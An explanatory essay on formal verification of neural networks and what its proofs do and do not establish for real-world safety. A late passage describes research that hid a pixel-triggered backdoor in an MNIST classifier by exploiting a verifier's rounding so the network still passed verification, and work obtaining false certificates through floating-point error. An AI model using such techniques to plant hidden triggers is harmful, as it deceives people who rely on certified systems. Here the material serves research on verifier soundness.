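# When mathematical guarantees about neural networks justify real-world safety claims

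## What a guarantee about a neural network says

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science in which researchers prove mathematical statements about neural networks. It grew out of formal methods, an older field in which researchers prove such statements about ordinary programs and computer chips. A typical result is a proof that a particular network will give a particular photograph the same label as long as no pixel changes by more than a stated amount. Such a result is a formal guarantee, meaning a proof that a mathematical model of a system has a stated property under stated conditions.

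People are interested in these proofs because neural networks are now used in areas such as vehicle control, avionics and medical diagnosis. A proof covers every input in a region, including those nobody would have thought to test, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. But the proof is about a mathematical function, not the whole car that a passenger needs to be safe. How much it is worth to the passenger depends first on exactly what it establishes.

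### Networks, specifications and verifiers

In a proof, a neural network is a function that maps input numbers to output numbers. Training sets the network's weights, a large collection of numbers that then stay fixed, so the same input always produces the same output. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, builds the function from layers, with each layer's output becoming the next layer's input. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple nonlinear function, called the activation function. The most important activation function for verification is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

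Anyone who has a neural network's weights can compute its output for a given input, but may still not know what it does in general. Bollig gives a network with three ReLU neurons and weights of 1, 0 and −1 that computes the larger of two numbers, which a reader can check by hand. A network of the same shape with weights like 0.33 and 1.13 is harder to check. It turns (3, 2) into 3.049 and (4, 9) into 9.026, so it appears to approximate the maximum. But no list of trials can show that it stays close to the maximum for all inputs in a range such as 0 to 100.

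Posing that question precisely requires a specification, which consists of a set X of inputs and a property that the outputs must have. The verification problem is to decide whether the network's output f(x) has the property for every x in X. A verifier is a program that tries to settle this by proof or refutation. In practice, verifiers search for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lacks the property (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). If the verifier finds one, the property does not hold for all of X, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. If the verifier shows that none exists, the property holds for every input in X.

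A verifier is sound if it never reports that a false property is true. It is complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete, so they sometimes return "unknown" for a property that holds, which wastes effort but doesn't mislead the user. A certificate is the record of what a method proved about one input or one system. An unsound verifier can issue one for a property that fails, and a user may well be worse off with that certificate than with none.

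Researchers have studied local robustness more than any other property. A network that gives an input x₀ the label c is locally robust at x₀ if it also gives label c to every input within a distance ε of x₀, called the perturbation bound. Distance here usually means either the largest change to any single input number or the ordinary straight-line distance. A classifier computes a score for each label and picks the highest, so local robustness means that the score for c minus the score for any other label stays above zero for all these inputs.

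Robustness is popular partly because it is easy to define mathematically. Nobody can state in mathematics which pictures show a dog, and Bollig remarks that if somebody could, the network would probably be unnecessary. Defining robustness takes only an image, its label and a distance. The definition doesn't require the label to be correct. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that returns the same answer for every input, which makes it certifiably robust everywhere but useless. A certificate also doesn't establish how much a real photograph can change within a particular ε.

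### A proof by interval bounds

A very small network is enough to show how the proofs work. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

At the input (1, 0.5) the two neurons compute 1.5 and 0.5, so the output is 1. The property to prove is that the output stays above 0 when each input may change by up to 0.1.

Interval bound propagation replaces every number in the calculation with a range. Here x₁ lies in [0.9, 1.1] and x₂ in [0.4, 0.6], so their sum lies in [1.3, 1.7] and their difference in [0.3, 0.7]. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU does not change them. The smallest output the ranges allow is 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and the largest is 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4. A few additions and subtractions therefore prove that the output is above 0.

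The true range is narrower. Both neurons are positive, so the x₁ terms cancel and f equals 2x₂, which runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The interval calculation gives a wider range because it treats the two neurons as unrelated. Its lower end of 0.6 combines the smallest possible sum, which needs x₁ = 0.9, with the largest possible difference, which needs x₁ = 1.1, and no single input can have both values.

If the inputs can change by up to 0.3, the sum lies in [0.9, 2.1] and the difference in [−0.1, 1.1], which ReLU cuts to [0, 1.1]. The output bound becomes [−0.2, 2.1]. This includes 0, so the proof fails, even though the true range is [0.4, 1.6] and the property holds. The output stays above 0 for every change smaller than 0.5, but interval bounds can prove this only for changes smaller than 0.25.

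Looseness in the bounds compounds with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this incidentally when they replaced tighter bounds with interval bounds at some points inside a network to save memory. The final bounds moved by less than a millionth in a test network with two layers of 256 neurons, by up to 5.6 with four layers, and by up to 792 with six. The results remained sound, but a bound that is off by several hundred will rarely prove anything useful.

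### Tighter bounds

Linear relaxation bounds each neuron by linear functions of the original inputs. This retains some of the dependence on those inputs that is lost when each neuron has only an interval. When a neuron's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the range includes ReLU's kink at zero, so the method encloses the curve between two lines. The upper line joins the curve's end points, giving ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l). The lower line is λz, for any slope λ between 0 and 1.

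In the example with changes up to 0.3, only x₁ − x₂ can take either sign, between −0.1 and 1.1. The upper line is roughly 0.917z + 0.092. Putting it in place of the second neuron gives

f ≥ 0.083x₁ + 1.917x₂ − 0.092.

The x₁ terms have nearly cancelled, as they should. The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2, where it equals 0.35. This is above 0, which proves the property. CROWN, a widely used method, carries such lines backwards through all the layers of a network. A refinement, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes λ by gradient ascent to make the bounds as tight as it can.

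When the lines are still too loose, the verifier uses branch-and-bound. It picks a neuron whose sign is uncertain and computes new bounds separately for the positive and negative cases. It keeps splitting until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. The example needs only one split. If x₁ − x₂ is at least 0, then f = 2x₂, which is at least 0.4. If x₁ − x₂ is negative, then f = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.9. The lower bound of 0.4 is exact. For networks with few inputs, a verifier may split the input region instead. In the example, dividing the square of inputs into quarters is enough for even the plain interval proof to succeed.

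| Method | Lower bound on the output, changes up to 0.3 | Proves the property for changes smaller than |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −0.2 | 0.25 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.35 | about 0.42 |
| Branch-and-bound | 0.4 | 0.5 |

### Why exact answers can be expensive

Each uncertain neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of positive and negative. Good bounds usually eliminate nearly all of these, but there is no known way to guarantee that they will, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Vorobyov and Ilyushin recount that Guy Katz and colleagues proved this in 2017, in the paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex. Nobody has a method that solves any NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all.

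The argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, 3-SAT, the task is to find values for true-or-false variables that meet every condition in a list. Each condition consists of three statements, such as "x₁ is true" or "x₂ is false", and is met if at least one of them holds. Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. For each condition, one neuron computes ReLU(1 − t), where t is the number of its statements that hold. This is 0 if the values meet the condition and 1 if they do not. A first output, equal to 1 minus the sum of these neurons, reaches 1 only when every condition is met.

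Inputs like 0.5 would break this construction, so two more neurons per variable compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A second output adds up these values for all the variables. The specification is that no input gives a first output of at least 1 and a second output of 0, so its counterexamples are exactly the solutions of the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore be fast on all such puzzles. A proposed counterexample can also be checked quickly, which is the other requirement for NP-completeness.

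The theorem concerns the worst case, and actual problems are often easier. The yearly competition for verifiers includes 100 random 3-SAT puzzles encoded as networks, with up to 100 variables. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four verifiers solved every one. In practice, NP-completeness means only that someone who gives a network to a complete verifier cannot know beforehand whether the answer will take a second or longer than anyone can wait.

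### Randomized smoothing

All these methods work through the network layer by layer, and they need more computation for larger networks. Randomized smoothing only requires running the network many times, without access to its internals.

To classify an input x, one makes many copies of it, adds random bell-curve noise of standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, runs the network on all of them and takes a vote. This procedure is a new classifier, the smoothed classifier, whose answer is the label that the network gives most often to noisy versions of x. Suppose the winning label has probability pA and the runner-up pB. Then no change to x of straight-line length below

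r = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. The symbol Φ⁻¹(p) stands for the point on the standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two points are 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is about 0.64.

The formula holds because a small shift of x moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. However the labels are arranged, after a shift of length d the winner's share is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) and the runner-up's is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). These bounds are equal at d = r. In the example, only a shift of at least 0.64 can reduce the winner's share from 90 per cent to 50 per cent. The argument doesn't depend on the network's size or design, so smoothing works with almost any model.

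The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. The original network may still change its answer after a tiny change to x, so anyone relying on the guarantee has to deploy the vote, which means running the network many times for each answer.

The guarantee is also probabilistic, because smoothing estimates pA and pB from a finite sample. Interval bounds and branch-and-bound instead give deterministic guarantees, which are true if the verifier is sound. Cullen and colleagues describe the standard remedy for sampling error, which is to use a cautious lower estimate of pA and a cautious upper estimate of pB at a confidence level chosen in advance. At 99.9 per cent confidence, the procedure has at most one chance in a thousand of overstating the radius because of an unlucky sample. If the estimates are right, no change inside the radius alters the answer, so the remaining 0.1 per cent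 is not the share of changes that are harmful.

Sampling also limits the certified radius. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, we can conclude only that pA is at least about 0.99993, at 99.9 per cent confidence. With σ = 0.5, the largest radius a sample of that size can certify is therefore about 1.9.

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, describes a tradeoff between formal verification, which gives firm guarantees but has serious problems scaling, and statistical methods, which suit uncertain systems better but give only probabilistic guarantees. Probabilities can also come from the range of inputs a system receives, as in guarantees about the prompts and responses of a language model.

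### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The competition, which ran in July 2026 with 13 verifiers, best shows the current scale of verification. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, often around two minutes. The main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound on graphics processors, settled 3,164 of them, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. Ladner and colleagues give results for each set of problems, and a few of these results show how widely they vary.

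| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Refuted | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, turn advice to avoid aircraft collisions | 13,000 | Required advice in given flight situations | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class for all points in a box around a sentence's paraphrases | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | Local robustness | 127 | 33 | 200 |
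| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Local robustness | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Local robustness, from one altered pixel to all of them | 18 | 0 | 18 |

When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu networks, checking a single property took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Now three verifiers settle all 186 problems in less than two minutes each.

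The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN handled the largest network in the table without difficulty, but failed on 77 of 200 cases involving transformers with a two-thousandth as many parameters. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, contain more kinds of nonlinear step than ReLU networks, and each needs its own enclosing bounds. The organisers of the transformer benchmark had already made the models shallow and narrow, and replaced one standard component, to make them easier to verify.

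The benchmark designers had removed the problems that a simple method could prove, so these success rates do not describe ordinary images. A fairer measure of everyday performance is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier also proves local robustness. Ladner and colleagues include figures for networks trained to make such proofs easier. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, one of these networks labels 83.5 per cent of test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.0 per cent when each pixel value may change by up to 2/255 of its full range. For a network of the same design trained for changes of 8/255, the figures are 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Networks trained in the ordinary way label well over 90 per cent of these images correctly, so training for provability reduces accuracy, and the reduction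 grows steeply with the perturbation bound.

A verification method can also be sound on paper while the program that implements it is not. The competition penalises wrong answers and refutations without a valid counterexample, and it recorded 94 of these for the verifier NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than any other verifier. But that benchmark contains hardly any false properties, so it could not have exposed an unsound verifier, and ACT received ten penalties on other problems. The 123 proofs by α,β-CROWN are the safer figure. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second overall and settled 3,108 problems without a penalty. Even a program without bugs can give wrong answers because of rounding in computer arithmetic.

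Guarantees now cover more than robustness. Competition problems include checking whether a predicted power-grid setting stays within physical limits, whether a controller keeps a small drone stable, and whether an output always rises when a certain input does. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses α,β-CROWN to check explanations of a network's behaviour. Researchers often claim that a small part of a network, called a circuit, accounts for some behaviour. The paper joins the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input, and proves that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance over a whole region of inputs. Circuits found using sampled inputs stopped matching the network under even tiny changes to the input.

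Memory is one obstacle to computing guarantees for larger networks. The weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons take up about 4 gigabytes, and calculating the bounds requires additional memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the weights across two graphics processors and got identical bounds with 34 to 39 per cent less peak memory on wide networks. This saving is not enough to handle language models with billions of parameters.

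Verification of language models such as GPT-2 still proceeds in pieces. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies GPT-2 and four other open models of one to two billion parameters. It examines how closely simpler stand-in networks, which researchers use to interpret a model's layers, match the original computation when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. Verifiers could bound the mismatch one layer at a time, but they could not carry the set of altered sentences from the input through the whole model. The paper therefore builds a new set of inputs at each layer from examples of altered sentences. Each guarantee covers one layer over its own set of inputs, and no chain of proofs connects it to everything a user might type.

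## The argument from a theorem to a safety claim

A proof about a network supports the claim that an aircraft or a car is safe only with four further premises. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. They take five measurements of an aircraft and an intruder, including the distance between them, the angles and the speeds, and give one of five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict" (no turn needed). *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a property written by the engineers of the collision-avoidance software: if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict".

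Suppose a verifier proves this. An engineer who wants to conclude that the aircraft will not hit an intruder ahead of it also needs the following premises:

1. Implementation: the theorem is true of the program that runs on the aircraft.
2. Specification: the formal property captures what the network must do.
3. Composition: if the network does that, the whole system avoids the hazard, which here is a near-collision.
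4. Operating conditions: the world meets the theorem's conditions.

Each of these premises can be false while the theorem stays true. The implementation premise fails if what the verifier examined differs from the program on board. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verifiers check a translation of the network into a standard file format, and that the mathematics may use exact real numbers where the computer rounds.

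The specification premise is doubtful even for this sensible-looking property. A network that advised a weak left turn in every such encounter would satisfy it, even when that turn leads into the intruder's path.

Composition requires the crew or the autopilot to act on the advice in time, and the aircraft to be able to turn fast enough. The network is also just one part of the software. A function e turns a real encounter into five numbers, the network f turns these into scores, and a function u turns the scores into advice. The crew depends on u(f(e(encounter))), but the theorem covers only f. Cordeiro and colleagues call this the embedding gap. If e gets the distance wrong, the advice can be dangerous even though f still has its proved property.

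The operating conditions are not met when a measurement falls outside the ranges in the specification, or when there is a second intruder, which the network has no inputs to represent.

If one of the premises fails, the aircraft may still be safe for other reasons, but the proof is no longer a reason to think so. Engineers can sometimes also prove part of the composition premise by modelling the aircraft's motion together with the network. Someone then has to show that real aircraft move as the larger model predicts.

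### Proved, reliable and safe

People often confuse four descriptions. A statement is proved if it follows from the definition of a mathematical model. A system is safe with respect to a specification if its actual behavior satisfies a stated safety property, whether or not anyone has proved it. A system is reliable if it does its intended job with few failures over a stated period of use. It is safe if the risk of harm from it is acceptably low.

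A theorem about a neural network can be true without supporting a safety claim. Cullen and colleagues warned of this with the example of a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. Its output never changes, so its local robustness at every input, for any perturbation bound, can be proved in one line without a verifier.

Suppose a car uses such a classifier to label each camera frame "pedestrian" or "clear", and the classifier always answers "clear". It is provably robust, so it is safe with respect to a robustness specification. But it misses every pedestrian, so the car will run people over. If pedestrians appear in one frame in a thousand, the classifier is still right 99.9 per cent of the time, which might pass for reliability. A classifier that always answers "pedestrian" has exactly the same robustness proof, but a car that relies on it will never move, so it will be useless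 but run nobody over.

The same theorem can therefore hold for a lethal system and a harmless one. Robustness is relevant to safety only if something else establishes that the labels are right. Certified accuracy partly does this, because it counts an image only if its label is correct as well as robust. A classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust, but on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common, its certified accuracy is only 10 per cent at every perturbation bound. Even a high certified accuracy would measure performance on a set of test photographs, not what the car does with the labels.

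### A bound on the probability of harm

The premises can be put into numbers. For an hour of use,

P(harm) ≤ P(theorem false of the deployed system) + P(conditions violated) + P(harm when both hold),

where "both hold" means that harm occurs although the theorem is true of the deployed system and the world meets its conditions. The inequality is true because every hour with harm in it falls under at least one of the three headings. Failures of implementation belong to the first term and failures of operating conditions to the second. The last term contains failures of specification and composition, along with harm that has nothing to do with the network, such as a burst tyre.

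The bound is pessimistic because it counts every violation of the conditions as a harm. Multiplying the probability of a violation by the probability that it leads to harm gives a more realistic figure.

Suppose the target is at most 10⁻⁷ harms per hour, or one in ten million hours. Suppose also that the theorem's conditions fail in 10⁻⁴ of hours, and that harm follows in one out of every 100 of those. These failures alone would cause 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ harms per hour, ten times the target. A fleet that drives ten million hours a year would average ten harms a year instead of one, even if the theorem were true of every car and nothing else went wrong.

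The proof may still have been worth the effort. Suppose that before the engineers retrained and verified the network, its mistakes under normal conditions caused another 10⁻⁵ harms per hour, and that the verified network makes none of them. The total then falls from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ harms per hour, an elevenfold reduction. But a stronger theorem about the same conditions would not reduce the total further. To get closer to the target, the engineers would have to make violations rarer or add a fallback that makes them less harmful.

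Even a small doubt about the theorem can also use up the allowed rate of harm. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a bug in the verifier has hidden a false property, and a false property would cause 10⁻⁵ harms per hour, the expected harm from this source is 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is the entire target. Every car in the fleet runs the same network, so a false property would affect all of them, whereas bad weather affects only some cars at a time. Most likely there is no such bug, but there is a 1 per cent chance of a hundred harms a year across the fleet.

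All these numbers are invented. Real ones are hard to get because even long failure-free testing supports only modest claims about rare events. The probability of conditions that nobody thought to list is even harder to estimate.

### The dispute over program proofs

Computer scientists argued about most of this long before anyone verified a neural network. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) held that verifying ordinary programs was bound to fail. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because others read the proof, restate it, generalise it and use it. An 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw. They thought nobody would give program proofs that kind of attention, because they are long, shallow and dull.

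"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" describes a hypothetical programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". The programmer would know that the program was formally correct, but not how reliable or safe it was, within what limits it would work, or what would happen beyond those limits.

De Millo and colleagues wrongly predicted that no real program of any size would ever be verified. Researchers have since verified an operating-system kernel, seL4, and a C compiler, CompCert. Neural network verifiers now settle thousands of problems in a competition without anyone reading the proofs; people trust the checking program instead. Lipton (2019) recounts in *A Polemical Overreach* that an editor chose De Millo and colleagues' paper for a collection of classics, though a colleague of the editor thought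 it too overstated to include.

Their points about specifications have held up better. People's requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, so getting from one to the other must involve an informal step that no proof covers. They also argued that proving a program matches its specification has value only if people derived the two independently. In practice, when a program fails, its developers revise either one in light of the other.

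This objection has some force for neural networks. In a local robustness specification, the required label is often the one the network gives the unaltered image, so part of the specification comes from the network being tested. Certified accuracy is less open to this objection because its labels come from people.

De Millo and colleagues also feared that faith in proofs would lead designers to remove safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a programming language made for verification, made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified. In terms of the bound above, if engineers drop a fallback because they trust a proof, harm becomes more likely whenever the conditions fail, and this could add more risk than the proof removes.

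The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied to the paper that year in a *Letter to the Editor*. He credited it with some excellent observations but objected that it contrasted sensible engineering done without verification with a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held, though he admitted there were quite a few of them.

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) begins with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack because its radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon. Participants in a hastily convened conference judged an attack unlikely, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

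Smith argued that a correctness proof for the warning system would probably not have prevented this. People write a program and its specification in terms of the same model of the world, and a proof shows that the two agree. Here the model left out the moonrise, so a specification based on it would have left it out too. Such a proof doesn't test whether the model matches the world, and neither does a simulation, because the simulated world also comes from a model. Smith wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency".

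A specification can fail to capture what people intended even when nothing in the outside world interferes. Smith's example is a program that takes a number C and must produce A and B such that A × B = C. A program that always answers 1 and C satisfies this specification. If the specification rules out 1, the program can still answer −1 and −14 when given 14. Smith acknowledged that trying to construct a proof often exposes such mistakes, because it forces people to spell out their model.

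The philosopher James Fetzer made the most sweeping attack. In *Program Verification* (1988), he accepted that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but argued that they cannot do so about programs, which act as causes in physical machines. He concluded that a fully reliable guarantee of a program's performance is impossible even in theory.

*Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise, 1989) reports a reply by William Bevier and two co-authors. They conceded that a physical AND gate does not always behave like the corresponding function in logic, but argued that the difference is small enough to ignore and that anyone who denies a useful relation between the two would have to give up physics as well. *Fetzer* (Ladkin, 2019) refutes in a few lines the claim that nobody can ever prove anything about a running program. If the specification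 is logically equivalent to "true", then every program meets it, including one running on real hardware, and the proof is a single step. But this specification forbids nothing, so the resulting guarantee is worthless.

Paulson (2025) says in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who believes proofs make testing unnecessary. Physicists prove theorems about models of planets and then check the predictions, and verified software is no different in principle. Paulson also notes that a driver who has tried a car on ordinary roads can guess how it will handle a steep hill, but a program that has worked well for years may fail on one unusual combination of inputs. This weakness of testing is a good reason to want proofs, and it applies at least as strongly to neural networks, which can change their answer after a tiny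 change to an image.

Barwise distinguished the correctness of a program from the correctness of a computer system, which includes its surroundings and users. People build computers and understand them well, so mathematical models of computers are unusually good. Models of users are far worse, and Barwise thought modelling the solar system was "a piece of cake" by comparison. On this view, Fetzer's objection does little to weaken the implementation premise, at least on ordinary hardware, but the gap between model and world remains serious for composition and operating conditions.

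An omission in the exchange shows how easily conditions get lost. Barwise quoted Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification, as saying that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be deduced from its text. The mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to point out that Barwise had left out Hoare's words "in any given environment". Barwise apologised but added that "environment" could mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them, and that Fetzer's conclusion depends on which meaning is used.

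Who checks the specifications has recently become a more pressing question. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties they have proved and what they are trusting. When seL4 and CompCert were developed, reviewers and the researchers' reputations gave some protection against trivial specifications, but that protection has weakened now that AI can produce verified software in bulk. Such scrutiny is the social process that De Millo and colleagues described for proofs, applied to specifications. People still have to judge whether the proved property is the one they needed, even if a machine checks the proof.

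### Bugs in verified software

There is also evidence, from formally verified distributed systems, about which premises fail in practice. These systems keep data consistent across several computers, even when machines crash and messages go missing, by following a protocol, a set of rules that is notoriously hard to implement correctly. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified research systems and found 16.

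| System | Connecting code | Specification | Verification tools | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Most of the bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Chapar's algorithms were designed for a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer value. The developers replied that consistency is guaranteed if communication behaves as their model requires, which is true but doesn't fix the bug. Verdi deleted its old saved copy of the data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between could lose the data.

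One of these failures occurred in the verified part. The leading server crashed when it had to send missing requests to a server that was recovering after falling more than 500,000 requests behind. A function generated from Verdi's verified code had run out of memory, and the proof did not cover memory use. Paulson writes that people don't seem to find bugs in verified code, but this example shows that this can be true only of the properties that somebody proved.

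The two specification bugs would have let faulty servers pass verification, although they did not make the servers misbehave. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to switch off its protection against carrying out the same request twice, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers did not regard this as a bug, because their definition of consistency didn't include that protection. A user who assumed that it did would still have expected a protection that the proof did not guarantee. In Chapar, a check in an example program tested a condition that the program had already established, so the check could never fail. Passing it was as uninformative as robustness is for a classifier that gives every input the same label.

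The worst tool bug could make IronFleet report that any program had passed, even one that asserted something false. When the underlying prover crashed, the output still contained a line reporting no errors, and the build tool stopped reading there. The prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because it came with incompatible library files. Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing whether verifiers reject false statements. This advice matters for neural networks too. The 2026 benchmark of small transformers, for example, contains hardly any false properties.

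The proofs did prevent some bugs. Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for protocol bugs in the verified systems and found none, while users and developers of four unverified systems had reported 12 in a single year. The comparison is loose because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users, and their bugs came from public reports rather than a deliberate search. But verification is a good explanation for the difference. A single programming mistake can cause an ordinary program to fail, but a verified component can lack a proved property only if the specification or verifier also contains a mistake that hides the programmer's.

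Tests of compilers gave a similar result. A group at the University of Utah generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. Fonseca and colleagues report that the group found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Eleven of the bugs were in CompCert, which comes with a proof that its machine code behaves like the source program. Six of CompCert's bugs produced wrong answers and were in an early stage that the proof did not cover. Another two arose because the proof's description of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction.

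The Utah group found bugs in the optimising stages of every other compiler it tested, but none in CompCert's, which its developers had verified. When the group reported bugs in CompCert's early stage, which was only partly verified, the lead developer extended the proof to cover more of it. The group then tested a development version from early 2011 for about six years of processor time and found no wrong translations.

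Careful debugging can also make compilers much more reliable. Regehr, a member of the group, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1, and found no bugs in CompCert. GCC, a widely used unverified compiler, produced wrong code only once in the first million. In the second million, neither GCC nor Clang, another unverified compiler, produced any. The test showed almost no difference between the compilers, but CompCert's proof has the advantage of also covering programs that weren't tested.

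People who work on verified software keep testing it after they have a proof. Gerwin Klein, who works on seL4, told Paulson that its developers still test parts of the implementation that the proof doesn't cover, namely code that the proof assumes is correct and kernel configurations that it leaves out. They also test verified functions to check that the specification describes the interface they intended, and they measure speed and timing. Finally, they test the kernel together with the libraries and frameworks that people use with it, because the proof doesn't establish that the combination works.

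## Whether the theorem holds for the network that runs

The implementation premise can fail even if every weight reaches the car or aircraft unchanged, because most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between the mathematical function and the running program the implementation gap. The gap is tiny for most networks and most inputs, but the proof must also hold for inputs where two labels have almost equal scores, and there a tiny difference can change the network's answer.

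### Why the order of additions matters

Neural networks usually compute with floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits, so it has no odd whole numbers above 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion). A computer therefore rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³.

Suppose a program computes 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ in 64-bit floating point. If it adds the 1 first, rounding removes it and the result is 0. If it does the subtraction first and then adds the 1, the result is 1. Both versions implement the same formula and round every operation correctly. In the 32-bit format usually used for neural networks, the same thing happens at 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

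A neuron's input is often a sum of hundreds or thousands of products, and the network's definition doesn't fix the order of addition. Graphics processors split such sums among many parallel units, and the split varies with the hardware. Software libraries have several algorithms for the same layer and pick one according to the workload, so the result for one input can depend on the batch size, the number of inputs processed together. Some software also merges neighbouring layers to save time, and libraries differ in how they round functions such as the exponential.

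ONNX, the standard file format that verifiers read, does not record any of these choices, so one file can correspond to many slightly different floating-point functions.

Cordeiro and colleagues cite accuracy differences of 2.9 per cent between platforms that repeated the same training run and 6 per cent between complete image-recognition pipelines. Neither figure measures the effect of rounding alone in a finished network, because small differences can build up during training and the pipelines also differed in camera noise and image processing.

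### Rounding inside the verifier

A verifier also rounds numbers. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, exploited this in MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns a specification into an optimisation problem and passes it to a general-purpose solver. The solver rearranges the arithmetic in ways that users can hardly control. The researchers designed small networks in which the solver's rounding eliminated a number that the answer depended on, much as the 1 disappears in the sum above.

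MIPVerify was tested on 8,500 variants of a network built to give different labels to different valid inputs. With each of three solvers, it failed to find a counterexample in any variant to the claim that all valid inputs get the same label. The networks had suspiciously large weights, but a version that disguised them worked almost as well.

Zombori and colleagues then attached one of these networks to a classifier for MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The combined network passed verification exactly as the original had, but brightening a single corner pixel could trigger whatever behaviour the attacker had chosen. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the backdoor either.

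MIPVerify's result here was wrong about the mathematical function itself, so a more careful verifier would have solved the problem. Changing the weights very slightly also stopped this attack, though Zombori and colleagues expect other attacks are possible.

### Rounding that the verifier ignores

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) got false certificates from MIPVerify without tampering with the networks. They trained one network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and picked 32 MIPVerify-certified images from each dataset. They dimmed each image until its certificate only just held, then searched within the perturbation bound for an image that the running network would classify differently.

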